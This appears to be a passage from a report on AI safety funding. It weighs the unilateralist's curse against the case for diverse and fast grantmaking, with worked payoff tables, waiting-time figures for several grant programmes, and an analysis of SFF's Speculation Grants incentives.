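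No funder or evaluator can block another's grant. Habryka wanted people with very different worldviews to be able to use the same system, and a veto would let each group stop the others' projects. The platform may refuse to handle a payment, but the funder can then send the money directly. Evaluators who think a project is harmful can leave it out of their rankings and argue against it, so the process screens mainly for quality and relies on persuasion to prevent harm. Evaluators also earn 2% of the money that funders direct through them, which rewards them for finding good projects but not directly for warnings that stop bad ones.

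Some people on the platform can also make grants before any discussion. A funder can give a "direct grantor" a budget for immediate grants, and if a project that received one gets money in the next round, that money first refills the budget. The funder can review these grants, have staff run through a checklist, or let them go out as fast as possible. With no review, the direct grantor is in the same position as a donor in the Nonlinear Network, except that the money belongs to someone else.

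A platform can fund a project that another has rejected. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the two donors behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, also joined the first round of Lightcone Commons, so a project that SFC had declined to facilitate could apply there and reach the same two donors. They would be in a position to know about the earlier decision, but other funders would have to ask or look for indirect signs. Manival, Manifund's tool for scoring applications, lets grantmakers search for such signs, for example that Open Philanthropy once funded a project but has since turned it down. Its developers offered this search for grantmakers who care about adverse selection, which one of them considered a real problem but less pressing than the shortage of great projects.

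## The case for diverse and fast funding

Every check on harmful projects also delays or stops some good ones. Defenders of donor networks think this does more harm than the checks prevent.

### Missed projects

Woods compared funding AI safety to investing in start-ups. A few experts can choose who should build bridges because that skill is easy to judge, but nobody can reliably tell which start-ups will succeed. Even Y Combinator, probably the best-known start-up investor of its type, misses many good ones. Woods thought choosing AI safety projects was harder still, because Y Combinator at least learns years later which of its investments succeeded. She concluded in *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)* that big funders will often be wrong, even if they are good at their jobs. She added elsewhere that they often have only one person read an application, and that a career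 academic may recognise a good academic but miss a good entrepreneur.

A member of Manifund's team made a similar argument in reply to Zhang's examples. They thought longtermist grants were more like early investments than university admissions. A university needs a high average across its students, while an early investor can accept 99 failures to find one company that returns a thousand times the investment. Scott Alexander's grants programme had funded the team member's earlier company, Manifold Markets, even though it looked "pretty sketchy" when it applied and Y Combinator had turned it down.

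They gave two examples of how 100 projects might turn out. The table compares funding all of them with using a filter that stops half of the harmful projects but also a fifth of the best ones. This report adds the filter as an illustration, and the totals leave out the money spent on projects that achieve nothing.

| Mix of 100 projects | Fund everything | Use the filter |
|---|---|---|
| One worth +1000, four worth −100, the rest about 0 | +600 | +600 |
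| Two worth +1000, three worth −1000, the rest about 0 | −1000 | +100 |

In the first mix, harmful projects outnumber great ones four to one, yet filtering does not improve the outcome. Zabel could therefore be right that a substantial fraction of rejected projects are harmful, and funding freely could still be the better policy, because the size of the harm matters as well as the number of harmful projects.

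The team member also believed that the best projects often don't look very good at the start. Suppose funders therefore cannot tell the projects apart, and each has a 10% chance of backing any one of them. Going from one funder to fifty raises the chance that a project gets money from 10% to 99.5%. This multiplies the expected total by about ten, from 60 to 597 in the first mix and from −100 to −995 in the second.

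Another commenter replied that an early investor can lose only the money they put in, whereas a grant can do much more damage than it cost. It might pay for combative outreach that convinces nobody, or support someone who handles dangerous information carelessly. The team member accepted this but guessed that the best projects are much better than the worst ones are bad.

Nobody has the data to check that guess, and one of Woods's examples counts against it. She said that people in AI safety cannot even agree on whether Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's most influential researchers, have done more good than harm. For Yudkowsky, she mentioned his possible influence on the launch of OpenAI. If people this prominent may have done more harm than good, the worst outcomes could be about as large as the best, as in the second mix.

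### Concentrated funding

Some people distrusted warnings about harmful projects because of who gave them. One commenter in *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)* had heard such warnings most often from people who later did the most harm to the effective altruism movement. Another said the warnings had served to centralise funding at Open Philanthropy, which had supported OpenAI and had strong connections to Anthropic. The second commenter wanted to tell donors about the risk and trust them to decide.

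The formula for P holds whatever the motives of the person citing it, but these complaints do affect the choice of remedy. If donors respond to the curse by deferring to one large funder, they replace many scattered errors with that funder's errors, including any bias it has.

Accusations of bias have continued. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026) reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, accused Coefficient Giving of not funding her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient (then called Open Philanthropy), works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders. These ties don't prove the accusation, because a funder that honestly thought a campaign would do harm would also reject it, and outsiders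 can't easily tell which motive was at work. In October 2026, according to Manifund, Coefficient said that it and its main donors' foundation would by default give away their stakes in the AI companies they invest in, to keep its policy funding independent. This removes a financial interest, but the personal ties remain.

Coefficient's share of the money is large. It gave $409 million of the roughly $566 million that the funders in Manifund's November 2026 table gave in 2025, or 72%. For 2026, the table lists $1 billion from Coefficient out of an expected $1.85 billion, or 54%. These shares are rough because the table counts some money twice, for example when Coefficient funds an organisation that makes grants itself. Two funders also have no figure for 2025, and Coefficient's $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks. Much of the expected fall in its share depends on $250 million from the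 OpenAI Foundation, which by November had not published a list of its AI grants.

The money is also less diverse than the list of funders suggests. Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's two main donors, is paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its 2026 main round. But the people who evaluated those applications were different from Coefficient's evaluators, so his money reached projects through more than one set of judgements. Coefficient has asked for more funders. In an October 2025 post quoted by Transformer, it urged others to "correct our blind spots and make new bets".

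The danger of depending on one funder is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues include cases where any one agent can block a good initiative, as when a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council vetoes a resolution. They call these formally equivalent to the original cases, "with merely the sign reversed". If five funders must all approve a project worth +1, there is a 58% chance that at least one will block it, the same as the chance that at least one of five funders pays for a project worth −1. The principle of conformity also applies here, so a funder with a veto should estimate the project's value on the assumption that everyone else approves, and be slower to refuse.

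A dominant funder has something close to a veto over projects too expensive for anyone else. If a project needs $20 million a year, dozens of small donors may like it and still be unable to cover the cost. A refusal can also discourage other funders. One commenter on Nonlinear's launch post complained that every funder asks new ventures why the other funders haven't already paid, and that ventures without connections therefore never get started.

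Zhang warned about adverse selection but also called centralisation "very dangerous". Well-coordinated grantmakers may all make the same mistake, and people may be afraid to criticise the only funder they can apply to. Independent funders would be more likely to notice an unusual but excellent project.

This is a good argument for several large funders, but not necessarily for fifty. In the model, good projects gain almost nothing from funders beyond the second. Fifty funders are much more useful than two or three only if the best projects look bad to nearly everyone who evaluates them.

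### The historical objection

Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle might not have done more good than harm if everyone had followed it in the past. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so a vote would have kept them secret.

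*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this admission with examples such as Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who told his colleagues to wash their hands. Loyalty to one's group, fear of punishment and the loss of funding or promotion already discourage people from acting alone, and the essay argues that a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. It recommends that people who want to stop a project point to a specific harm instead.

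Bostrom and colleagues had already offered several answers. The successes of people who acted alone may be easier to remember because they were more extreme, even if failures were more common. Some failures are remembered too, such as Thomas Austin's release of a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, which started a plague that destroyed large areas of farmland. The vote could also include people outside the group able to act, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg. And even if acting alone has done net good, this may be because people used to be far too deferential and the curse happened to offset that. Scientists now win prizes for originality, so there may be less excessive deference left to correct.

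Several of the examples do not test the model, because the model assumes that everyone involved wants the common good. A commenter on the essay made this point about Galileo and the Pentagon Papers, and it applies even more clearly to Tubman and Schindler, who were defying slaveholders and Nazis. Semmelweis is a better test, since his colleagues presumably wanted their patients to live. But a hospital can count deaths before and after doctors start washing their hands, and AI safety donors rarely get such clear feedback.

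The answer about deference leaves open whether AI safety donors today are too cautious or too bold. Some applicants give up after one rejection, and some funders wait for someone else to pay first, which suggests too much deference. But other donors deliberately look for projects that others avoid. *Find funding fast*, a 2026 post from Manifund, describes a programme in which Leo Gao asked for unusual, ambitious ideas "that others might be hesitant to fund". He had made ten grants of $10,000, mostly for technical work. Asking for such ideas is a sensible way to find neglected projects, but it also invites applications that other funders rejected for good reasons.

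### The argument for speed

In May 2026 an AI safety field-builder argued on LessWrong that independent donors should give quickly and trust their own judgement. Good projects often waited three to six months for a decision. The midterm elections were a few months away, and the Trump administration was still working out its position on AI. New organisations need years to earn the trust of politicians and journalists, so the same money will achieve less in 2028 than in 2026.

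The writer also expected a wave of new money from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's employees. These donors would at first have to choose from existing organisations, so their options would depend on small early grants. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), which announced the LTFF's successor, similarly argued that large grants to established organisations depend on earlier small ones. Independent money also matters to organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

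Waiting times in late 2026 varied widely. The table uses figures from Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the *Rapid Grants* page of BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation that began making grants on a large scale in 2026.

| Programme | Size of grant | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | 5 days on average |
| Falcon Fund (on Manifund) | Mostly $25,000–$150,000 | About a week |
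| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | Up to $200,000 | 12 days on average |
| Transformative AI Fund | Typically $10,000–$150,000 | 6–8 weeks, recently longer |
| Coefficient Giving, capacity-building | Varies | Within 3 months |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, full round | Varies | 6–8 months for the whole process |

Someone who needs a small sum no longer has to wait months for it. But BlueDot's 1,181 rapid grants averaged only about $3,000, and an organisation that needs $1 million for a campaign has fewer quick options.

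The May 2026 argument is weakest in its case for independent donors to fund the public campaigns and political work that large funders avoid, because these projects are among the hardest to undo. When a political window is closing, a good campaign is more valuable, but there is also less time to repair the damage from a bad one.

People also disagreed about this in 2023. One participant in *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)* thought there might be only months left to secure a moratorium on AI development, so funders should lower their bar and worry less about downside risks. Another replied that work on specific, verifiable safety standards was going quite well and that careless campaigns could ruin it. They disagreed partly about how things would go without the campaigns, which matters because a failed campaign can do little further harm if the outlook is already terrible.

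### Speculation Grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has combined fast individual decisions with a slower evaluation afterwards. About 40 people, called Speculators, can each approve grants alone, according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*. Each has a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 and can approve a grant within a week of the request. Speculators are expected to tell each other about their decisions. If all 40 independently judged a project at −2, the model gives a 60% chance that at least one would approve it.

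Evaluators in the next full round then assess the grant, and their assessment determines how much the Speculator can give away in future. In the fund's own example, a Speculator with $200,000 approves a $50,000 grant. The evaluators like it, the fund adds $99,000 to her budget, and she ends up with $249,000. If they had thought it worthless, she would have had $150,000 left.

This gives Speculators a reason to choose well, but it may not discourage harmful grants. A commenter on *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source* pointed out that if the lowest possible rating is zero, a disastrous grant reduces the Speculator's future budget no more than a useless one. The fund divides a pot of new budget among the grants in proportion to their ratings, so a grant that evaluators rate far above all the others takes most of it. With a pot of $4 million, a 10% chance of such a rating is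 worth nearly $400,000 in expected future budget, for a grant that might cost $50,000. A Speculator who wanted a bigger budget could therefore gain by backing a project that was net-negative in expectation. The fund does warn that a badly rated grant can hurt the Speculator's reputation.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. A Speculation Grant guarantees an application a place in the round, and most applications that no Speculator liked were never evaluated, so the figure doesn't show what share of all applications Speculators approve. It also doesn't measure harm, because the 95% could include excellent, useless and dangerous projects in any proportion. Measuring harm would require someone to follow up on the projects and record damage separately from failure.

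The fund can also stop Speculators from acting. Habryka, who helped design the system, told Manifund's founder in Chen's *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that in 2026 the fund blocked Speculation Grants to all advocacy organisations. He said this affected about 25 organisations that had been relying on the money, and guessed that it delayed $3 million to $10 million. Habryka was planning a rival platform at the time, so he had reasons to stress the fund's faults. A few people overruled about 40 others, which is the reversed curse. But a hasty advocacy grant can do lasting damage, so the fund may have been right to slow these grants down, even if it announced the decision far too late.

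Grants are hard to recover once paid. In October 2026 the fund withdrew a recommendation because of a grantee's public statements, but it had already paid him an earlier Speculation Grant.

### Two of Zhang's cases

Some donors funded projects they were sure the LTFF would fund, to get the money out faster. But the fund had already rejected some of these projects, and one of its grantmakers found others that seemed unlikely to meet its bar. Donors who thought they were saving an applicant a few weeks were sometimes overriding a rejection they did not know about, when asking the fund first would have taken very little time.

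Zhang drew the opposite conclusion from the other case, that too much caution can have downsides or even do net harm. An application sounded promising, but a few things in the applicant's history were mildly worrying, so Zhang started to investigate. Another grantmaker soon funded the applicant, apparently without making the same checks. When Zhang followed up later, he was reasonably sure that none of the worries had come true.

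One good outcome is weak evidence against checking applicants, though. If one in ten worries about an applicant is justified, nine in ten investigations will look like a waste of time afterwards. Whether they are worth it depends on how much damage the one bad applicant could do and how many good applicants would give up while waiting.

### Which grants can be fast

A grant is fairly safe to make quickly if the worst likely result is that the money achieves nothing. This is usually true of grants for computing power for an experiment already under way, travel to a conference, or a few months' salary for someone changing careers. BlueDot's rapid grants started with this sort of expense. *We've given out $50,000 in Rapid Grants* says that the programme looks for concrete work in progress and a specific cost that is holding it up. Bridge grants can also be fast if the donor confirms that another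 funder has already examined the project and agreed to pay.

Some technical work makes AI more capable or produces information that others could misuse. Such projects need an evaluator who knows the subject. Lobbying, public campaigns and large recruitment programmes also need a slower decision, because the damage they can do is hard to undo. So do applications from people whose record nobody has checked, if the work would give them power over vulnerable people or access to sensitive information.

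Grant size is a convenient test of which grants need more scrutiny, but it can be misleading. BlueDot has used an extra check for grants above $5,000, which makes sense when the main risk is wasting money. But a $3,000 grant can pay for a damaging open letter, and $100,000 in salary may do no harm. Even when a campaign is urgent, a donor can take a day to ask the most likely earlier funders whether they turned it down, and why.
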